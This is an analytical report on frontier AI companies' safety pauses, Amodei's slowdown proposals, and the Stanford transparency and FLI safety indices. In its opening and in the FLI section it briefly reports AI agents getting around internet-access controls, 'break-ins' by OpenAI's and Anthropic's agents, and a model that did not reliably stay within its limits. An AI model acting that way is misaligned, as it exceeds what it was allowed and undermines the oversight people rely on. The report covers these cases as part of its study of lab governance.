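OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. A wider pause followed in September, after an agent in training got around the controls on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given. In a November post, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back and acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow releases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after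 the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for monitoring at about 20%.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better.

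Astra was an unusually direct test of a written promise. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. In August, when OpenAI thought Astra might reach that level, it restricted work on the model. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, set out stronger safeguards. OpenAI seems to have followed the spirit of the rule, but it wrote the Critical standard only when it had a model that needed one, and it judged for itself whether it had met that standard. Outsiders can see that OpenAI paused, but they can't tell whether it waited long enough.

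It is hard to say how much the pauses set the companies back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google kept going and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. For customers, OpenAI's delay was fairly short. By early December the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi considered intelligent but in many ways less useful than its predecessors.

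### Amodei's case for slowing down

In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency requirements, which Anthropic had mostly favoured until then, were no longer enough. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most capable models and a government agency to have the power to block them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, he proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The first step would be embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for anyone else. Labs in the United States and other democracies would then coordinate, and China would eventually join a wider arrangement. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President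 Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media called the essay an attempt to shut China out.

The sequel of 30 November gives more detail on legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei's proposals included risk assessments before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop its successor. Anthropic had already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research. Amodei still opposed a full pause because he thought it would be impractical and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

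He also defended Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top". He said that when new employees tell him they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an example of how competition could reward caution. But the evidence is his own recollection, and thezvi pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices.

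Some critics thought the proposals too weak, including Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Others thought the proposals self-serving. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

Anthropic's private requests to lawmakers are a useful check on these essays. A draft bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in the autumn, and it didn't include the proposals on pacing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said these ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. That's believable for a draft circulating in September. Still, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*,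 thezvi considered it a bad sign that the company would start with such a weak bill, and objected to how far it would have overridden state laws.

### Whether competition was the cause

The leading labs released new models so often in 2025 and 2026 that almost any late document or weakened promise would have come within weeks of a competitor's release, whatever the reason for it. A rival's launch shortly beforehand is therefore very weak evidence that competitive pressure was the cause.

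The companies' own explanations are better evidence, although blaming rivals is convenient for them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both include provisions about rivals, so competition clearly affected what the companies were willing to promise. But nobody has published internal records showing that competition affected a launch decision, for example that managers refused safety staff another month because of a competitor's plans.

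The pauses show that competition doesn't always stop companies from slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic did so while they were close rivals and Google was still releasing models. But the incidents had made it riskier to carry on as before, since another breach could have led to lawsuits, regulation and a loss of customers. Each company may also have found it easier to slow down because the other was doing so, as the models of repeated competition predict.

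Anthropic's delay of its next model is harder to attribute to immediate pressure, because Amodei said no incident had triggered it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and some readers had already dismissed his September essay as marketing for the sale. A reputation for safety might well attract investors, but postponing the next product is an unlikely way to attract them. I think the delay is moderately good evidence that the company will give up some speed for safety, even though its policy no longer clearly requires it to.

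Amodei said he would extend the delay if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Unless Anthropic publishes the goals it needs to meet before January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it resumed training because the work was finished or because Google was getting too far ahead.

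## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 for how much each tells the public about its main model. A team based mainly at Stanford University has produced it since 2023. The team asks every company the same questions, which allows comparisons that one company's late system card does not. Rishi Bommasani, one of the team's leaders, already thought developers were becoming less transparent when Stanford HAI announced the first edition.

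| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | All 14 companies wrote reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies wrote reports, and the team searched for information on the other six |

The exact average for 2025 was 40.69, which some accounts give as 40. No newer edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe the models that companies considered their best in about May 2025, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3.

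A low score is evidence that a company is secretive towards the public, not that it acts unethically. About two-thirds of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from a change in which companies the team scored, so the fall is weaker evidence than it looks that AI companies are becoming more secretive.

### How the team scores a company

Each of the 100 indicators is worth one point. The 2025 edition divides them into three groups, called domains:

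- **Upstream** (34 indicators) covers what goes into a model, including training data, computing power and cost.
- **Model** (30 indicators) covers the model itself, including its design, test results, risks and safeguards, and how the company released it.
- **Downstream** (36 indicators) covers what happens afterwards, including who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it reports incidents.

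For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 prominent developers, aiming for a mix of countries, business types and kinds of model. Seven agreed to write a report answering all 100 questions, and had four to six weeks to do it. The team then compiled reports on six others it thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For these it used the companies' websites, model cards, research papers and regulatory filings.

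An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude searched the same kinds of sources. Wan and colleagues report that it found relevant information they had missed on about 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on about 8. It also returned material that only seemed relevant, so the researchers checked everything it found and set all the scores themselves.

Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and could reply. On average, companies clarified or added to their answers on 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A final score therefore reflects what a company disclosed in its reply as well as what it had already published.

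### What earns a point

A company earns the point for one of the upstream indicators only if it discloses both the type and the amount of the main hardware it used to build its model.

| Company and year | What it disclosed | Enough for the point? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Yes |
| AI21 Labs, 2025 | About 1,500 processors of three named types, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google | Yes |
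| Meta, 2025 | 7.38 million hours of processing on Nvidia H100 chips | No, because it gave no number of chips |

Meta's 2025 figure could mean 10,000 chips running for a month or 1,000 running for ten months. But it is more useful for estimating how much computing went into the model than AI21 Labs' answer, which doesn't say how long the chips ran. A year earlier, AI21 Labs gave exact numbers for each type of chip, and it lost no points for becoming vaguer. Scoring each indicator as yes or no makes the index easier to check, but it misses differences like these.

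Since 2025, a company that lacks a figure has been able to earn the point by saying so and naming the business that holds it. The team generally also gives credit when a contract forbids disclosure, as long as the company is clear about the contract. This is fair to a developer that rents its computing power and never sees the electricity bill, but it means that a high score can reflect a company's openness about what it doesn't know. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 100% on usage data and IBM scored 80%, although both said they lacked important information about how their customers used their models.

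### The 2025 scores

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Meta |
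| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Index team |

Some of the earlier scores in this table were calculated by adding or subtracting the changes that Wan and colleagues report. AI21 Labs has a range for 2024 because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of the research centre that runs the index, reports only that the company's score fell by less than 10 points. The 2025 paper also gives two different scores each for Anthropic and Meta, and the table uses the ones that fit the published average.

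The companies form three clusters. The top three average 78, the next seven average 36 and the bottom three average 15. Most of the best-known labs are in the middle cluster. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and to let outside parties such as auditors see it. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduced those risks.

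Wan and colleagues conclude from this wide spread that transparency depends mostly on how much each company cares about it, since all of them face the same market. That is probably too strong, because the companies don't have equally valuable secrets. IBM estimated that its model had cost about $10 million to build, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues also found that the companies whose models probably used the most computing power were the least open about it. IBM has shown that a large company can answer nearly every question and stay in business, but not that OpenAI could do so without helping Google.

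### What companies keep to themselves

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. They averaged 15% on the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and 31% on how they acquired it. The averages were 26% for computing power, 25% for usage and 29% for impact. By comparison, companies scored 69% on how they release models and on their rules for users, which customers need to know anyway.

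Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the properties of their training data. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, though news organisations have reported many licensing deals. Copyright lawsuits give companies an obvious reason to withhold this information. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so by March 2026.

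Companies are much more open about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help to sell a model, while disclosing a risk could help someone sue. Only three companies published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model.

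Because the total adds all these topics together, it can hide important differences between companies.

| Share of points earned, 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired training data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% | 100% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

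OpenAI's total of 35 is only four points above Meta's, but OpenAI disclosed far more about risks and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly withheld details that would help a competitor and disclosed more about safety, which is close to what Bostrom's argument about openness supports. Their low totals are therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than those of Meta and xAI, which disclosed little of either kind of information. But competition doesn't excuse every gap, since secrecy about training data also protects a company from people whose work it may have used without permission.

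The companies' explanations support the claim that competition makes them secretive. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google declined to disclose information on 30 indicators and gave more specific reasons for some of them. For example, it said that a figure for training compute could help competitors work out its approach when combined with other details. It also argued that people could use such details to find security weaknesses, or tamper with its training data if they knew where it came from. These two leading labs were explaining why they withheld particular facts, so their answers are more informative than a general remark about racing, although trade secrets are a convenient reason for a company to give.

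### Open models, business customers and the Frontier Model Forum

Five of the companies let anyone download their main model, and they averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight that didn't. But the difference comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged about 80. The three most influential open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged about 30, which is lower than the closed companies' average.

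The type of customer seems to matter more. Wan and colleagues classified companies by whether they offered a consumer app, direct access for software developers, or both.

| Main customers | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68 |
| Both | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 23 |

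A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's legal and practical risks, so it has good reason to ask about the training data. Few people who use a chatbot for recipes would choose it based on what its developer discloses about that data. Demand from business customers is therefore a plausible explanation for the scores, but four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored slightly below the overall average. One company also declined to take part because it thought this sort of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, which is at odds with the pattern in the scores.

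The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded body that works on the safety of advanced AI. Wan and colleagues assessed five of its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain nothing from a high one. They found no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

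OpenAI and Anthropic are especially alike, with the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not, for its scheme to reward people who find flaws and its policy on deleting users' data. Labs with similar products and the same rivals might well make similar choices without any agreement between them or concern about their rank.

### How much of the fall is real

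The Foundation Model Transparency Index's drop from 58 to 40 coincided with changes between editions in the companies, the questions and the method of collecting information. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) nevertheless reported the drop as a decline in overall disclosure. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, a separate annual report, repeated the finding that transparency had declined in 2025.

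The team scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other seven lost points. On average, the nine fell by 5 or 6 points, about a third of the headline fall. The remaining 11 or 12 points come from comparing different groups of companies. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left the index had averaged over 60. The newcomers may be as secretive as their scores suggest, but their addition to the index isn't evidence that they became more secretive in 2025.

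The changes that Wan and colleagues list in a footnote average −15.5, a much larger decline that is close to the headline figure. The listed changes are Amazon −2, Anthropic −5, Google −6, OpenAI −14, Meta −29 and Mistral −37. But the list covers only companies whose scores fell, and it omits AI21 Labs, which had a fairly small fall.

**How information was collected.** Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote their own in both years, scores fell by less than 2 points on average, but IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points while Meta and OpenAI lost a combined 43. The other three companies had smaller losses.

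Unlike IBM, the major labs scored about the same on average in 2025 as in 2023. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 38 in 2023, rose to 50 in 2024 and fell back to 38 in 2025.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team adapted 36 from earlier ones and wrote 55 new ones, on subjects such as training data generated by other models. It made some criteria stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Other criteria became easier to meet. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, instead of every source. Nobody has rescored the 2024 reports under the new criteria, so the net effect on scores is unknown. The gains at IBM and Writer show only that higher scores were still possible.

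The cleanest test would be to count the points the same nine companies earned on the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues compared the companies' answers on those indicators, but they give examples and no totals.

Those examples do show that some companies withdrew information. The clearest case is AI21 Labs, the company with the third-highest score. It stopped publishing its figures for compute, energy use and carbon emissions, and instead referred readers to its suppliers' environmental programmes. The questions on these subjects had barely changed, so stricter criteria can't explain the missing figures. The company also stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024.

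OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which it had identified as Microsoft a year earlier, and published less about how it enforces its rules for users. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Among other things, it stopped describing the stages of its models' training and the kinds of harmful request the models should refuse. Mistral's loss of 37 points is harder to interpret because the team scored a downloadable model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and had to write the second report itself.

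The small drops at Amazon, Anthropic and Google could be entirely due to the new questions. Reduced disclosure probably accounts for a good part of the fall at Meta and OpenAI, because each company wrote its own report in both years and Wan and colleagues identify specific facts that the companies stopped disclosing. This supports the claim that some leading developers became more secretive, but not that the whole industry became 17 points less transparent in a year.

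A newer study, *What Carries Forward?* (2026), avoids one of these problems by applying the same 24 indicators from the 2025 index to 41 releases, or groups of related releases, from 17 families of language models. Readers can therefore compare a model with its predecessor. But the study covers only pretraining, and only base models (those not yet trained to follow instructions) that people outside the company can use, so it can't measure whether labs have become more open about risks.

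### What companies disclose when someone asks

The 2024 edition gives the best evidence that the index changes what companies do. After the team asked for reports, companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every company that was also in the first edition revealed something new. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha, the new information accounted for roughly half their points.

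Some of these disclosures were modest, such as several companies' statements that they didn't pay people to create training data. Others were more substantial, including several companies' first figures for their training compute. The team had no comparison group, so some of the information might have come out anyway. But companies published it in reports written for the index, which makes the link between the index and the disclosures fairly direct. The disclosures also suggest that part of the secrecy in 2023 came from nobody having asked the right employee, since a company wouldn't give up a valuable secret for a point on an academic index.

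The effect was smaller in 2025. Sixteen companies had promised the White House to protect their models' weights from theft, but by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies described their security measures, some for the first time because the team had asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly. Anthropic and Google earned the point for describing security measures, even though they cite competition or security when withholding other details.

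Companies can easily reverse voluntary disclosures, as AI21 Labs did, and they can also stop taking part. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write a report, but only 30% did in 2025. The share fell partly because the team contacted more companies that had never taken part. Still, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined, and all seven companies that agreed had done so the previous year. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

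An index also gives companies a reason to tailor their answers to the scorers. In 2025 the team supplied an example answer for each question, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the same format. This makes the answers easier to compare and may not make the facts in them any less useful. But a company with a dedicated employee and a good template will score better than an equally open company without them.

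### What a score leaves out

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and those that left it to the index's team averaged 25. To test whether the first group was simply more open, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on things anyone can see, such as whether a model's weights are available to download. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of those six points and the others averaged 3.5. The first group does seem to be more open, but the gap is smaller than in the full index. The effort of writing a report probably explains some of the rest. However, Anthropic didn't write a report and still scored 11 points more than OpenAI, which did, though Anthropic spent a lot of time discussing its scores with the team.

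The weighting is another problem, because a company earns as much for disclosing its carbon emissions as for publishing the results of its risk tests. Nine indicators deal with computing power, including one each for energy, carbon and water, while only five deal with the model's risks. That may suit a reader who cares mainly about the climate, but one who fears a dangerous model would learn more from the scores for risks and safeguards than from the total.

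A company's score doesn't depend on the size of the figures it discloses. Meta reported that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as a year of electricity use in 268 American homes. It would have earned the same point for reporting a hundred times as much. The team scores companies' official statements and doesn't inspect the companies to verify them. The index doesn't measure how well a company manages danger, which the Future of Life Institute attempts to do with its safety grades.

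The index is least helpful for assessing the fear that companies are building powerful AI in secret. The team scores one released model per company, and no indicator covers models used only internally, so a company could score 100 while concealing a much more powerful one. The closest indicator requires a roadmap of upcoming models and products, which nine companies provided.

The team has some ties to the companies it scores. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final by then and that Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's work. The Stanford centre behind the index also has partnerships with Google and with IBM, whose score of 95 is the highest ever. Wan and colleagues say these partnerships didn't affect the results. Google's score fell by 6 points, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism towards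 it. The team publishes every company's report, so readers who doubt IBM's score can check its answers.

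## The AI Safety Index and other outside assessments

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on how responsibly they develop and release their models. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. This index assesses responsibility, which the Stanford index deliberately leaves out. But its grades depend on both what companies do and what they disclose, and a low grade doesn't always show which was the problem.

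### How the experts set the grades

The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and testing by outsiders before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Models' results on safety tests, privacy, major incidents and military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a company's framework identifies risks, sets thresholds and assigns responsibility |
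| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Technical documents, incident reports, voluntary pledges and positions on AI laws |

Staff chose nine companies, mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, and whether the companies were still investing in new models. Staff also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

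The AI Safety Index draws on evidence collected until 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and other groups' tests of the models. It also included a survey of 34 questions on matters companies rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and how they handle models used internally. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

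Seven outside experts, among them the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, a C 2 and an F 0. Reviewers compare each company with a written standard, not with its rivals. In information sharing, for example, an A requires detailed disclosures that outsiders can verify, and a company that withholds or distorts safety information gets an F. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

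Because of the June deadline, the grades don't reflect the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that became public over the summer, or the pauses that followed.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December and covered eight of the same nine companies.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
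| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's grade fell because its score dropped by 0.03 points, to below the 2.3 needed for a C+. One passage of the 2026 report still lists its grade as a C+. None of the top three companies' scores changed by more than 0.07 points over those six months, so the index provides no real evidence that they became more or less responsible.

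The larger falls at xAI and DeepSeek are also hard to interpret, because two of the eight reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, and the institute had added indicators on major incidents and military use. DeepSeek dropped from a D to an F in governance, although the institute found no reports of the company retaliating against a whistleblower, so some of that fall may come from harsher grading.

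Every company did badly in existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six failed. Reviewers gave the leading companies some credit for publishing safety research and supporting outside researchers, but thought none had a credible plan for controlling the systems they were trying to build. Evan Hubinger likewise admitted that Anthropic did not yet have such a plan.

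The panel also criticised the top four companies for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause. Reviewers thought Google DeepMind's latest framework had effectively voided commitments in earlier versions. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

On the website of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Russell goes further, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policies don't quite support that. Anthropic's, for example, lets the company go ahead without adequate safeguards in some circumstances, which is different from planning to. Still, four companies made similar changes, and some of them made their new promises depend on what competitors do. That makes it less likely that problems specific to Anthropic caused its change.

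Some of the evidence on current harms relates more directly to ethics. xAI failed the current harms domain after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of minors. Reviewers marked Meta down partly for its record on children's safety, over which a jury had found against it for $375 million.

They were also concerned about military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. People disagree about whether working with an army is unethical. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, a fairly clear case of a company putting a principle ahead of revenue. But when an interviewer asked about an air strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children at a school in Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't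 know how the military had used the system. So a company may be unable to disclose some uses of its model because it doesn't know about them.

### What safety reports leave out

System cards are one of the main sources for the risk assessment grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in this domain. Anthropic and OpenAI had each received a B six months earlier. Reviewers found three gaps at nearly every company.

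No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the panel assessed. Such a trial measures how much better people do at a potentially harmful task with the model's help. Without one, a system card can show that a model answers difficult biology questions, but not how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon. The 2025 edition had already counted the lack of a trial in Anthropic's latest round of tests as a step backwards.

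Almost no company had a clearly independent party check its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their outside testers. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, but it gives testers a reason to please the company. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI acknowledged that they restricted what testers could publish before a model's release. Z.ai was the only company that let testers publish without censorship. Z.ai received a D+ for risk assessment in that edition and an F in the next, when reviewers found little or nothing to assess.

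OpenAI was the only company to explain when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model. It said that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so OpenAI's staff were using the model widely before outsiders had finished checking it for dangers.

OpenAI's answer is some of the most direct evidence about internal deployment, and it supports the worry that companies use powerful models before anyone outside has properly examined them. It also counts slightly in OpenAI's favour on secrecy, because the company revealed something unflattering that its competitors did not discuss. Those competitors may have done the same thing or been more careful.

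Only some of these gaps are evidence of secrecy. A company that restricts what testers can publish is being secretive, but one that never runs an uplift trial has no result to hide. It may be taking too little care, or it may think that a slow and expensive trial would be out of date by the time it finished.

### What counts as information sharing

Only about half of the ten indicators for information sharing are about disclosure. Two cover technical documents: the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything, and the behaviour specification, which describes how the company wants the model to act.

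Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts and a behaviour specification, though the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the prompts left out the descriptions of the tools the model can use. OpenAI had a behaviour specification of about 28,000 words but kept its system prompts private. xAI had released some prompts after two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions, one of which led the chatbot to make racially charged statements. The other six companies published neither, though Meta had promised a specification.

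Another indicator covers whether companies tell governments about serious incidents and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI replied that it had no written requirement to notify any external body, although California law now obliges it to report some incidents. In its framework, Google DeepMind says only that it will "aim to" inform the authorities if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company hasn't dealt with.

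Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to use the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. Bostrom thought this kind of openness would do the most good and the least harm. The forum said in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which members or what they had shared, and outsiders have no other evidence that the sharing is happening.

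Most of the remaining indicators cover a company's public positions, such as whether it has signed the European Union's code of practice, whether its leaders talk about catastrophic risks and whether it supports laws on AI safety. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for changing its position on state laws, and Google for lobbying that didn't match what the head of Google DeepMind says about the dangers. Such inconsistency is a reason to doubt a company's good faith, but a company could publish everything about its models and still lose marks on these indicators for opposing a bill.

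### Comparison with the Stanford index

Eight companies appear in both indices. The institute's Winter 2025 grades are the fairer ones to compare with Stanford's latest edition, because both came out in the same month.

| Company | Stanford index, 2025 (out of 100) | Information sharing, Winter 2025 | Information sharing, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | A- | B+ |
| Google | 41 | C | B- |
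| OpenAI | 35 | B | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | C- | D- |
| Meta | 31 | D- | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D+ | D |
| Mistral | 18 | – | D- |
| xAI | 14 | C | D |

Z.ai, which Stanford didn't score, fell from a C- to a D.

Both indices put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ahead of the other five, and both now put Mistral and xAI near the bottom. The agreement on xAI is recent. In December 2025 Stanford ranked it joint last of 13 companies, while the institute's panel gave it a C, the fourth-best result of eight. xAI had published system prompts, answered the institute's survey and signed the safety chapter of the European code, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, often talks about extreme risks. Stanford's index gives only one point out of 100 for publishing a system prompt and none for a chief executive's statements about such risks.

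OpenAI's results also differ between the two indices. It scored below Stanford's average but got a B or B- from the panel. These results are compatible because about a third of Stanford's indicators cover what goes into a model, which OpenAI mostly keeps private, while none of the institute's indicators for information sharing do.

The indices can give the same subject very different weight. One of Stanford's 100 indicators is whether a company discloses its policy on protecting whistleblowers. The institute's index has a domain with four indicators that makes up a sixth of the overall grade, and three of the four are about whistleblowing. If reviewers weighted those four equally, whistleblowing would account for an eighth of a company's overall grade.

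The institute also asks how good a company's whistleblowing policy is and whether the company follows it. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had joined OpenAI in publishing its policy. Meta kept its full policy private but described it in the survey. Reviewers thought the contents reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had written a memoir about the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Although the dispute isn't about AI safety, a Meta employee thinking of speaking out about a model would probably take note of it.

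### Other outside ratings

Some projects assess individual products rather than whole companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, systems that can do tasks with some independence. It covers their legal terms, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation and safety. Assessing products is useful because a company can document a model thoroughly but say little about the agent it builds from that model. The agent may be able to browse the web, run code or spend money, and the model's documents may not cover the risks this creates.

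SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks. When the Future of Life Institute grades these frameworks, it uses SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, although its own panel sets the grades. Similar rankings from the two would therefore be weaker confirmation than the agreement with Stanford, whose team collected its own information. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran two other sites that tracked companies' safety work and claims, but he last updated them in September 2025.

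Companies can also describe their own practices through a voluntary scheme set up by the G7. They answer a standard set of questions on seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had taken part by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The common format makes the answers easier to compare, but nobody outside the companies has to verify them.

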